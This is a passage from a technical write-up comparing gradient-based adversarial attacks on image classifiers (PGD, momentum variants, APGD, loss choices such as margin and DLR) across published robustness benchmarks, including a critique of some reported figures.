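LM-PGD needs both momentum and its lower limit to succeed in this example. On its third step, the lower limit forces it off the small peak, and the loss drops from 3 to −1.8. Momentum helps it cross the dip two steps later. Without momentum, the pixel jumps between 0 and 4 until the lower limit falls to 0 after 15 iterations, then stops at the small peak. If the attack instead used the slope of the rising side at exactly 3, LM-PGD would succeed on its third step, and the version with a lower limit of 0 would succeed on its second.

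The example also shows why step counts are a poor measure of distance. The boundary is at d = 7 for every attack, but line search from 0 to 8 reaches it in one step, heavy-ball momentum in four and LM-PGD in five. PGD never reaches it, so GAIRAT would give the image the lowest possible weight.

### An adversarial example on the other side

Now suppose the loss keeps falling for all d above 3, and the steep climb is on the negative side of the budget instead. The loss still equals d for d between −6 and 3, but below −6 it equals −10d − 66, so it rises as d decreases. The model misclassifies the image when d is below −7, and the adversarial examples are as far from the clean image as before.

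None of the attacks in the table finds the adversarial examples. At d = 0 the gradient points to the right, so every attack starts by moving away from them. PGD and Nesterov's method follow the same paths as before, while heavy-ball momentum moves between 0.5 and 6.8 for the first 20 steps. Both line searches stop at d = 3. LM-PGD swings between −1.8 and 7.3 until its lower limit falls to 0, and then also settles at 3.

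A restart can help because it may begin on the other side of the dip at d = −6. From any starting point below −6, plain PGD with a step of 2 climbs to the edge and succeeds. A random start within the budget has a 12.5% chance of landing there, so the attack succeeds about 74% of the time with 10 restarts and about 93% with 20.

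## What the changes find across many models

How much momentum and a better step size help in practice depends on the networks evaluated, since it is easy to construct a one-pixel example in which any one of these attacks beats the others. The largest controlled comparison is in the paper that introduced AutoAttack, where Croce and Hein ran seven versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness.

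### Seven attacks on 43 models

Three of the seven versions were plain PGD with fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Three more used the same steps with APGD's momentum, and the last was APGD itself. Each maximised cross-entropy for 100 iterations from each of five starting points, so all seven took the same amount of computation. The table shows robust accuracy on six of the models. It leaves out the ε/10 results, which are close to those for ε/4 on these models, and adds AutoAttack's figure for comparison.

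| Model | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Momentum, ε/4 | Momentum, 2ε | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019, CIFAR-10 | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.79% | 61.84% | 61.47% | 59.53% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.99% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.88% | 91.97% | 90.29% | 91.03% | 89.40% | 88.50% |
| Wong2020, MNIST | 87.40% | 90.19% | 86.30% | 87.23% | 84.74% | 82.93% |
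| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 66.79% | 57.31% | 66.50% | 61.15% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 36.03% | 34.19% | 36.04% | 35.97% | 32.38% | 18.50% |

By Croce and Hein's count, APGD did best on 32 of the 43 models, although two of these were ties. Average robust accuracy over all 43 was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under momentum with a step of ε/4, the best fixed setting on average.

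On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the differences are small. For Carmon2019, adding momentum to PGD with a step of ε/4 fooled the network on a net 7 more images out of 10,000, and switching to APGD added another 32. AutoAttack, which also uses other losses and search methods, added a further 194.

The gains are larger on MNIST. On the Wong2020 network, adding momentum to PGD broke 110 more images, and switching to APGD broke another 156. Croce and Hein also found that PGD reached a much lower loss without momentum than with it on the two MNIST networks where they tracked the loss. The larger perturbation budget may be part of the reason. At ε = 0.3, a pixel's value can vary over more than half of the brightness scale, so the gradient at one point is a less reliable guide to the rest of the allowed range.

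APGD still misses many adversarial examples on MNIST. On all nine MNIST networks, one run of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found adversarial examples for more images than five runs of APGD did. On the Wong2020 network, Square Attack left 83.07% of images correctly classified.

### Defences on which the longest step works best

The results were the opposite for feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training. Plain PGD with a step of 2ε broke about 950 more images than with a step of ε/4. Adding momentum to the 2ε attack made it break 384 fewer images, and APGD did slightly worse still.

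With a step of 2ε, plain PGD moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to a limit of its allowed range at each iteration, so the attack jumps from corner to corner of the budget. Croce and Hein suggest that this works as a kind of gradient-guided random search on models where ordinary gradient ascent fails. Momentum dampens the jumps, and in the two-pixel example it cut them to less than half of the allowed range. On an ordinary network, this helps because the attack can then reach points between the corners.

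For 17 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, plain PGD was stronger with a step size of ε/4 than with 2ε. Adding momentum to the 2ε attack made it stronger on all 17, by a median of 1.27 percentage points. For the other eight models, 2ε was the better step size, and momentum weakened the attack on seven of them, by up to 6.7 points.

Nearly four fifths of APGD's 0.84-point average advantage over plain PGD with a step of ε/4 comes from nine CIFAR-10 models, these eight unusual ones and the k-winners-take-all network. Plain PGD did best on all nine with a step of 2ε, and on six of them it was stronger than APGD at that step size. Part of the average advantage therefore comes from comparing APGD with a fixed step that was too short for these models.

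Choosing the best of the six fixed settings for each model gives an average of about 53.6%, slightly lower than APGD's 54.00%. This takes six times the computation, because the evaluator has to run all six. So APGD's main advantage is that it usually comes close to a well-tuned fixed step without any tuning.

These results also make it less clear that momentum caused the gain from Li's Nesterov attack on feature scattering. The attack's sign steps were up to twice as long as PGD's, and longer steps alone lower robust accuracy on this defence by 9.5 points.

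All seven attacks greatly overestimated the robustness of the feature scattering defense. The strongest measured 57.31% robust accuracy, more than 20 points above AutoAttack's figure. An evaluator could not have detected this error by using momentum or any of these step sizes.

### Separating momentum, the step rule and restarts

The published results allow a rough separation of three effects. Comparing PGD with and without momentum at ε/4 gives the effect of momentum. Comparing APGD with the momentum version at ε/4 gives the effect of APGD's step rule, including its returns to the best point found. For restarts, Croce and Hein also report a single 100-iteration run of APGD on each model, which can be set against the five runs. The table shows the median reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points:

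| Models | Momentum | APGD's step rule | Five runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 models where ε/4 beats 2ε | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 8 CIFAR-10 models where 2ε beats ε/4 | 0.01 | 2.78 | 1.97 |
| 9 MNIST models | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.07 |

On the 17 ordinary CIFAR-10 models, momentum typically broke three more images out of 10,000, a difference that could come from the choice of random starting points. The step rule typically broke 17 more. Both effects were much larger on one model, which Shafahi and colleagues (2019) trained with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training. Momentum lowered its robust accuracy by 1.10 points, and the step rule lowered it by another 1.20.

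Restarts had the largest effect in two of the three groups, but they took five times the computation. The other two changes required no extra computation. These figures don't show whether one run of 500 iterations would have done as well as five runs of 100.

The momentum column needs a further caution because APGD's momentum is weak. It does not speed up a pixel whose gradient keeps its sign. It can dampen an oscillation but does little to carry a pixel across a dip in the loss. No comparison on this scale has tested the much stronger momentum of LM-PGD or MI-FGSM on defended models, so attacks that use it could find more or less than these figures suggest.

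Under ℓ2, the differences between the attacks almost disappear. Croce and Hein repeated the comparison on five CIFAR-10 models and one ImageNet model. With cross-entropy, the results of the seven attacks on each CIFAR-10 model were within 0.21 percentage points of one another, and a fixed step beat APGD on two of the five. This is probably because the curved surface of the ℓ2 ball shortens the sideways part of each step.

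For most ordinary models, a fixed step of ε/4 loses little attack strength, and Durgule describes it as consistent with common practice in 2026. Some other conventions are riskier. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends a step of ε/N for N iterations on tabular data with normalised features. With ε = 0.30 and ten iterations, the step is 0.03, well below the 0.10 that worked best in the paper's own tests.

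### A 2025 comparison that favours plain PGD

Doldo and colleagues compared APGD with fixed-step PGD on seven CIFAR models and reached the opposite conclusion, that PGD is often the stronger attack. They ran AutoAttack's own APGD code with cross-entropy loss and 100 iterations from each of five starting points. They gave PGD up to 500 steps of ε/4 per image and tested it with and without jumps to a new starting point after a cycle.

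| Model | Dataset | APGD | PGD, jumps after a cycle | PGD, stops at a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.03% | 45.02% |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.33% | 40.30% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.68% | 38.93% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 47.85% | 48.19% |
| Carmon2019 | CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 61.92% | 62.02% |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 58.78% | 59.05% |
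| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.34% | 59.61% |

On four of the seven models, Doldo and colleagues found robust accuracy 7 to 11 points higher under APGD than under PGD. These figures would make APGD a poor default attack if they were right, but one of them conflicts with an earlier result. For Carmon2019, Doldo and colleagues reported 69.35% robust accuracy under APGD, whereas Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% with one run and 61.47% with five. APGD therefore missed almost 800 images that it had broken with the same settings in 2020. The two papers' results for plain PGD on this model agree to within 0.2 points, so the discrepancy is specific to APGD.

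A short public AutoAttack log in RobustBench's quick-start guide supports the 2020 figure. The guide runs two attacks on Carmon2019, using the first few CIFAR-10 test images, and gives the model's AutoAttack figure as 59.53%. The model classified 46 images correctly, or 92%, which implies a sample of 50. PGD from the Foolbox library left 58% robust accuracy. One run of APGD on cross-entropy broke 19 of the 46 images and left 54%. At the success rate that Doldo and colleagues report, APGD should break about 10 of the 46, and the chance of breaking 19 or more would be about 0.4% if the images were a random sample. Fifty images are far too few to rank PGD and APGD, but the result makes the 69.35% figure look doubtful.

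The APGD figure for WRN-70-16 looks normal, but it can also be checked against *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026). That paper tested what appears to be the same network, with the same clean accuracy of 75.22%, and one run of APGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 48.12%. Doldo and colleagues' five runs left it at 48.41%, although extra runs cannot raise robust accuracy. Doldo and colleagues also state that switching APGD to a different loss made only a marginal difference, whereas Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that the same switch lowered robust accuracy on this network by 4.2 points.

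The most likely explanation is a fault in how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD. The fault doesn't seem to be too few iterations, since their counts are exactly 500 for every surviving image. Architecture alone doesn't explain the gaps either, because XCiT-L12 shows a large gap on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. An error in the budget or the pixel scale could produce gaps like these, but the published details don't show whether there was one.

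The evidence is weaker for the other three models with large gaps because it rests mostly on their similarity to Carmon2019. Published AutoAttack figures don't resolve this because they don't include separate results for APGD on cross-entropy. Two of the three, Improving_edm and Improving_trades, use adaptive smoothing, which might genuinely hinder APGD. Until someone reruns the attacks on these models, the results are not good evidence that momentum or adaptive steps weaken an attack.

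On the three remaining models, PGD with jumps and APGD had the same maximum of 500 iterations. APGD's figure was 0.22 and 0.96 points lower on two models and 0.56 points higher on the third. These differences are consistent with the small gains from 2020.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that the 2020 comparison was unfair to PGD, because cycle detection would have let PGD use its iterations for more restarts. This is true in principle, but it made no visible difference on the one model both papers tested. On Carmon2019, PGD with jumps left 61.92% robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein's five fixed runs of 100 iterations left 61.86%. Cycles form so late on this model that a limit of 500 iterations rarely allowed more than one or two starts. The argument should be stronger for networks such as R18_ddpm, where PGD usually cycles much sooner.

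Their ImageNet results do support plain PGD. On four of five ImageNet models, PGD with 1,000 steps of size ε/4 came within one percentage point of AutoAttack's figure. Since AutoAttack includes APGD, replacing PGD with AutoAttack's version of APGD could gain at most one point on those models. The gap was larger on the smaller images, up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100.

### AttackBench

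Attacks are hard to compare when researchers give their own methods more computation or better settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same models and allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by the size of the perturbations it needed, rather than by robust accuracy at one budget. They compared it with an imaginary best attack that, for each image, uses the smallest successful perturbation any of the tested attacks found. Suppose this reference attack needs a perturbation of 2/255 for one image and 6/255 for another, and 6/255 is the most it needs for any image. Its perturbations are then a total of 4/255 below that maximum. An attack that needs 3/255 and 6/255 is a total of 3/255 below the same maximum, so its score,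 called optimality, is 3/4, or 75%. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%.

PGD and APGD work within a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark ran them ten times per image, choosing budgets to close in on the smallest one that worked. This left about 100 iterations for each run. The table gives optimality under ℓ∞ on the five CIFAR-10 models. BIM, also called I-FGSM, is PGD without a random start.

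| Model | PGD (AdvLib) | BIM (Foolbox) | APGD (original code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.9% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Certified defence | 94.2% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 97.3% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 81.9% | 83.5% | 93.2% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 95.9% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

APGD had the highest score of the three on every model, but it led BIM by more than 2.7 points only on k-winners-take-all. That defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. APGD also made one of its larger gains on this defence in the 2020 study.

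The ranking changes on ImageNet. Under ℓ∞, a version of APGD that tries several specific wrong classes scored highest, at 99.2%. BIM, which has no momentum, averaged 98%, and the best version of APGD on cross-entropy or a similar untargeted loss averaged 97%.

Cinà and colleagues looked for features that the best attacks share. Most of the leading attacks under the various norms reduce their step size during the run, and no first-place attack uses a fixed step. Few use momentum. This agrees with the 2020 results, where the step rule mattered more than momentum, but the evidence is weaker because the attacks also differ in their losses, their projections and much else.

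An image that even the reference attack breaks only near the largest budget has almost no effect on the score, whether or not another attack breaks it. An attack could therefore get stuck on many of the hardest images and still score close to 100%.

The choice of software often mattered more than the choice between PGD and APGD. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, PGD scored from 77.4% in the ART library to 96.9% in AdvLib. APGD from ART averaged 77.5% on the five CIFAR-10 models, compared with 97.5% for the original code. Cinà and colleagues attribute the same problem under ℓ1 to the number of random starts. ART uses five by default and the original code uses one, so ART's version runs out of passes before trying the smaller budgets.

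The TorchAttacks version of APGD failed on batches of images, making one forward pass and no backward passes, but was among the best attacks when given one image at a time. On ImageNet, APGD's original code scored 39.1% under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the two maximise different losses by default. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the original code did very well on CIFAR-10 with the same cross-entropy loss, and Foolbox's BIM, which also uses cross-entropy, scored 98% on ImageNet. Problems like these make a fault in the 2025 comparison more plausible.

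### What a different loss finds at the same cost

In 2020, Croce and Hein also repeated all seven attacks with two other surrogate losses. One was the margin loss. The other, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. The table shows average robust accuracy over the 43 models:

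| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered the average by 4 to 5 points, and switching from a fixed step to APGD lowered it by 1 to 2. But about three quarters of the difference between APGD on cross-entropy and APGD on the margin loss comes from three models, where cross-entropy fails almost completely or very badly. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses.

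Al-Najjar and Jelasity's 2026 comparison uses newer networks and leaves APGD's momentum and step rule unchanged. In their simplest variant, APGD uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR after that. All the untargeted attacks in the table took 100 steps and about the same time. The last column shows targeted APGD, which aims at specific wrong classes and took five to eight times as long.

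| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.29% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.70% |
| WRN-28-10, TinyImageNet | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.28% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.45% | 83.86% | 83.68% | 83.63% |

Under ℓ∞, replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 5 points on these networks. That is at least ten times the 0.2 points that momentum and the step rule together typically gained on ordinary CIFAR-10 models in 2020, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. Even the choice of loss for the initial gradient made a difference of 0.56 to 1.08 points, which suggests that an attack's initial direction can matter more than refinements to its later steps.

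## When the gradient itself is useless or misleading

Line search and momentum both depend on the gradient of the surrogate loss. Neither helps much if that gradient is zero or points away from every adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

### How cross-entropy gradients vanish

A CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues trained in 2019 is a clear example. It labels 81.30% of clean images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked it with their seven versions of PGD, using each of three surrogate losses. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the seven:

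| Loss | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | Momentum, ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |
| Margin | 40.28% | 42.30% | 40.21% | about 40% |
| DLR | 51.99% | 44.62% | 50.03% | 44.50% |

Momentum and APGD's step rule made no difference with cross-entropy, but with the margin loss even plain PGD came within 0.06 percentage points of AutoAttack's 40.22%.

The reason lies in the formula for the cross-entropy gradient. The loss is −z(y) + log( exp z(1) + … + exp z(K) ). Differentiating the first term gives −∇z(y). Differentiating the logarithm gives each class's logit gradient times that class's probability, p(1)∇z(1) + … + p(K)∇z(K). Since the probabilities add up to 1, the two parts combine into

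∇CE = sum over all wrong classes i of p(i) · ( ∇z(i) − ∇z(y) )

Each wrong class contributes a direction that raises its logit relative to the correct one, weighted by its probability. If the model is very confident in the correct class, all of these weights are tiny. With two classes, they depend on the gap between the logits as follows:

| Gap between the logits | Probability of the wrong class | Cross-entropy in single precision |
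|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to 0 | 0 |

A sign step discards the gradient's size, so a small gradient is not a problem by itself, but it can round to zero. Networks usually run in single precision, which cannot represent a number as small as 10⁻⁴⁸, so at a gap of 110 the whole gradient becomes exactly zero. It can reach zero at smaller gaps too, because backpropagation multiplies these weights by other small numbers on the way to the pixels.

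The sign of zero is zero, so a pixel with a zero gradient doesn't move. If every pixel has a zero gradient, each trial point in a line search is the current point, and momentum has no previous step to carry over. The stationarity measure c is also zero, as it would be if the attack had finished. If a few pixels keep a nonzero gradient, the line search still can't rank its trial points, because the loss rounds to 0 at all of them once the gap exceeds about 17. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, each attack succeeded on 236 images, probably because the network was less confident on them and the gradient wasn't zero.

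### The logit-rescaling test

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number shrinks the gaps between them, which can restore the gradient. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's predictions don't change. Croce and Hein divided this network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy each time, using 1,000 test images. Without rescaling, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero and the attack barely worked. Rescaling alone gave a much lower and more accurate robustness figure.

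Any adversarial example for the rescaled model also fools the original. If measured robust accuracy changes a lot with the divisor, the attack failed to find existing adversarial examples at the divisors that gave higher accuracy.

Factors above 1 can also help. Hitaj and colleagues lowered GAIRAT's apparent robustness by multiplying the logits by ten. A possible explanation comes from the gradient formula. Suppose the correct logit is 3 and the wrong ones are 1 and 0. Cross-entropy then weights the two wrong classes in a ratio of 2.7 to 1. Multiplying the logits by ten changes this to about 22,000 to 1, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class with the higher logit, as it would with the margin loss. Dividing them by ten changes the ratio to 1.1 to 1, so the attack pushes towards both classes almost equally.

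### The margin and DLR losses

The margin loss is also called the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner. It and the DLR loss both compare logits directly:

margin = (largest wrong logit) − z(y)

DLR = margin / ( z₁ − z₃ )

Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits, so DLR needs at least three classes. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, of which the first is correct, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2 and DLR is −2/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The table shows what happens when the logits change:

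| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11 (10 added to each) | 0.143 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 (each multiplied by 10) | 0 after rounding | −20 | −0.5 |
| 3, 5, 1 (wrong prediction) | 2.143 | 2 | 0.5 |

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes the first two but not DLR. The margin loss is much less sensitive to this scaling than cross-entropy, because its gradient is multiplied by the same constant and keeps the same signs. Only an extreme constant could make that gradient overflow or round to zero.

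Both new losses are positive exactly when the model makes an error. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They warn that even an input that maximises an inconsistent loss may fail to fool the model. Cross-entropy can be inconsistent when there are three or more classes.

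Across the 43 models, Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. The way DLR weights the logits may explain both results. Write a for the correct logit's lead over the runner-up and b for its lead over third place, so that DLR is −a/b. Differentiating gives

∇DLR = (1/b) · ( ∇z₂ − (a/b)∇z₃ − (1 − a/b)∇z(y) )

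With logits of 10, 2 and 1.5, a/b is 0.94. The attack then gives raising the runner-up 17 times as much weight as lowering the correct logit. Nearly all the remaining weight goes to lowering the third logit, which does little to cause an error. This could be why DLR did worse than the margin loss on Atzmon and colleagues' network. But giving the correct logit so little weight is an advantage when its gradient is misleading.

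### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the gradient of one term can dominate that of the other. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the total gradient follows the larger one, even when only the smaller one leads to an adversarial example.

For example, suppose an attack can change a single pixel by any amount d from −2 to 2. The wrong logit is 2 − 1.5d. The correct logit is 4 − 2d for d above −0.2 and 4.4 below that.

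| d | Correct logit | Wrong logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At d = 0, moving right lowers the correct logit at a rate of 2, and moving left raises the wrong logit at a rate of 1.5. The margin's gradient therefore points right, and PGD moves to d = 2, where the model is still correct. Line search and momentum only get PGD there sooner. An attack whose objective is to raise the wrong logit alone moves left and succeeds once d is below −1.6.

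Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance using only the pixels where the two terms' gradients have opposite signs. They split these pixels by which term has the larger gradient, add up the absolute value of the total gradient in each group, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. A high ratio is a warning sign, but it doesn't predict how much an attack will overestimate robustness. The ratio can also fall during an attack.

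Their remedy, the margin decomposition attack, maximises only one term of the margin for the first 20 of 100 iterations. That term is the largest wrong logit in one run and minus the correct logit in the next. The attack then maximises the full margin for the other 80 iterations. The step size decays from 2ε to zero in each stage.

They also tested whether momentum or restarts could solve the problem, on four CIFAR-10 defences with strongly imbalanced gradients. They ran the 100-restart PGD attack and the momentum attack on 1,000 random test images. The momentum attack was MI-FGSM with μ = 1, 40 steps and two restarts:

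| Defence | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 restarts of 400 steps | MI-FGSM | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 72.48% | 70.70% | 73.25% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 68.64% | 64.10% | 70.79% | 42.16% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.86% | 56.00% | 62.41% | 39.91% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 60.95% | 64.08% | 51.52% | 39.39% |

On the first three defences, 40,000 PGD steps per image lowered robust accuracy by only 2 to 5 points. Momentum left it 1 to 3 points higher than plain PGD did, though the choice of images may explain part of that gap. Momentum probably also does worse because the dominant term keeps pulling in the same direction, so accumulating gradients reinforces the error. Two figures in the last row appear to be swapped, because 100 long runs should break a larger share of images than one short run. If so, momentum was weaker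 than plain PGD on all four defences.

Separating the terms accounts for only part of the improvement, because margin decomposition also takes much longer steps. On the adversarial interpolation network, Croce and Hein's plain PGD with DLR and a fixed step of 2ε had already reduced robust accuracy to 46.72%, close to margin decomposition's 45.07%. On the sensible adversarial training network, the same PGD attack left robust accuracy at 48.09%, about 8 points higher than margin decomposition did. AutoAttack reduces it further, to about 36% on the first network and 34% on the second.

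One cause of the imbalance is label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability below 1 and to share the rest equally among the wrong classes. This flattens the wrong logits and shrinks their gradients. Ma and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without it:

| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
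| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing seemed to add 6 to 11 points of robustness under PGD, but there was no gain under the stronger attack.

The usual checks for gradient masking did not detect this. On all four defences in the earlier table, PGD beat a single-step attack, succeeded on every image when the budget was effectively unlimited, and did better than attacks transferred from another network. Ma and colleagues also tried 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images that PGD had failed to break, and found no adversarial examples.

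### Switching losses during the attack

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that margin decomposition may work because it switches losses rather than because it rebalances the gradients. Their own attack switches between cross-entropy, the margin and DLR, all of which combine several logits and could therefore suffer from imbalance. With the same step-size schedule, it beat margin decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 models, by an average of 0.12 points over all 15. But those 15 include none of the six models that Ma and colleagues found to be most affected by imbalance, so the comparison doesn't show whether the explanation holds for those six.

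The attack divides its 100 iterations equally between the losses, and each stage starts where the previous one ended. Combining cross-entropy with either of the other losses beat using either loss alone on all 25 models tested, which included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. Switching between the margin and DLR losses made almost no difference, probably because the two are similar.

Much of the gain comes from trying two losses. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, Antoniou and colleagues also ran separate 50-iteration attacks with cross-entropy and the margin loss, both starting from the clean image, and counted an image as broken if either attack succeeded. This lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.77 points compared with 100 iterations of the better single loss. Starting the second attack from the first one's result lowered it by another 0.28 points.

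The order matters too. Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin was 0.40 points stronger on average than the reverse. Their example with a linear classifier suggests why. The image has two coordinates, −0.45 and −0.8, and the logits are

z(1) = 0.3x₁ − 0.3x₂

z(2) = x₁ − 0.01x₂

z(3) = −0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

In a three-class example, class 1 is correct and class 2 is the runner-up, but class 3 has the nearer boundary. With the margin loss, the attack moves toward class 2 and gets stuck at the edge of the budget. Cross-entropy gives both wrong classes similar weight at first, which brings class 3 close enough to take over. The published ℓ2 budget of 0.4 is too small for any attack to succeed, because the nearest boundary is 0.50 away. With a budget of 0.6, cross-entropy succeeds on its second step and the margin loss never does. A line search would not help the margin attack, because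 it has already reached the best point for class 2 within the budget.

The margin loss can also fail in attacks that aim for a particular class. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) reports runs in which two other classes alternated as the highest-scoring class because the attack lowered only one of their scores at a time.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's attack, which uses cross-entropy first and then DLR, is a minimal version of loss switching. They also tested the reverse order, which was weaker than using DLR throughout. On their smaller CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 67.67% with cross-entropy first and 69.55% with DLR first.

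The strongest version adds a few initial steps that push the image away from the class currently ranked tenth, until the class in that rank stops changing. On the same network, this left 67.44%, only 0.15 points above the targeted version of APGD, and took 275 seconds instead of 1,938.

### Discontinuous models

Changing the loss doesn't help much if the model's output jumps as the image changes. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) introduces a network designed to behave this way. Its activation function keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero.

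Suppose a layer computes the values 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 1.0, and k is 2, so the layer outputs 3.0, 2.9, 0, 0. If a small change to the image raises the third value to 2.95, the output becomes 3.0, 0, 2.95, 0. An increase of 0.15 has changed two outputs by almost 3 each. Later layers can amplify such jumps. Xiao and colleagues prove that in wide layers even small input changes are likely to alter the set of winners.

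Between jumps, the network is linear and has a well-defined gradient, but this gradient describes only a tiny region. It carries no information about the jumps that determine the loss further away.

Xiao and colleagues' original evaluation gave one such CIFAR-10 network a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and it included a momentum attack. Croce and Hein's later results were much lower:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
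|---|---|
| FAB | 79.28% (same as clean accuracy) |
| APGD on cross-entropy, one run | 39.99% |
| APGD on cross-entropy, five runs | 32.38% |
| APGD on DLR, nine target classes | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 queries and ten restarts | 8.0% (500 images) |

Square Attack changes random patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. Giving it more computation cut robust accuracy by more than half. The resulting accuracy is far below what any version of APGD reached, even allowing for a sampling error of about 1.2 points from using only 500 images.

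Adding momentum to PGD with a step of ε/4 made no measurable difference on this network. Backtracking line search would probably do badly, because the Armijo test is guaranteed to pass only for steps short enough to stay within one linear region, where the loss can increase only slightly. A grid search with long steps has a better chance because it compares actual losses on both sides of the jumps, but its direction would still be close to arbitrary, so it would amount to a small random search.

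Smoothing the loss is a more direct solution. Comparing the loss at separate points captures its jumps, which averaging ordinary gradients from nearby points misses. A staircase, for instance, has a slope of zero on every step, so the average slope is also zero even though the staircase rises. *Beware the Black-Box* reports that an earlier white-box attack on this defence used 400 PGD iterations and a special averaging technique to estimate the gradient.

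SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* demonstrates an attack of this kind, adapted from Tramèr and colleagues. At each step, the attack estimates the gradient from differences in the loss at 300 points within 0.03 of the current image, nearly the full budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 100% against PGD from the Foolbox library, 60% against a version that kept the best point instead of the last, and 20% against the attack with the smoothed gradient. The demonstration used only five images, so each image counts for 20 percentage points, and the smoothed attack needed at least 30,000 forward passes per image.

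### Randomised models

Some defences add randomness to the model, so the same image can produce different logits and a different gradient each time. The standard response, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over n independent runs of the model at the same point:

g = ( ∇L₁(x) + … + ∇Lₙ(x) ) / n

Averaging n gradients reduces the noise by a factor of √n. If a pixel's average gradient is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, a single gradient has the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with about 87% for an average of 20.

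Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they ran APGD on randomised CIFAR-10 models. They then measured accuracy as the mean over five runs of the model on the altered images:

| Model | Original evaluation | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five noisy ResNets | 51.48% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 52.8% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
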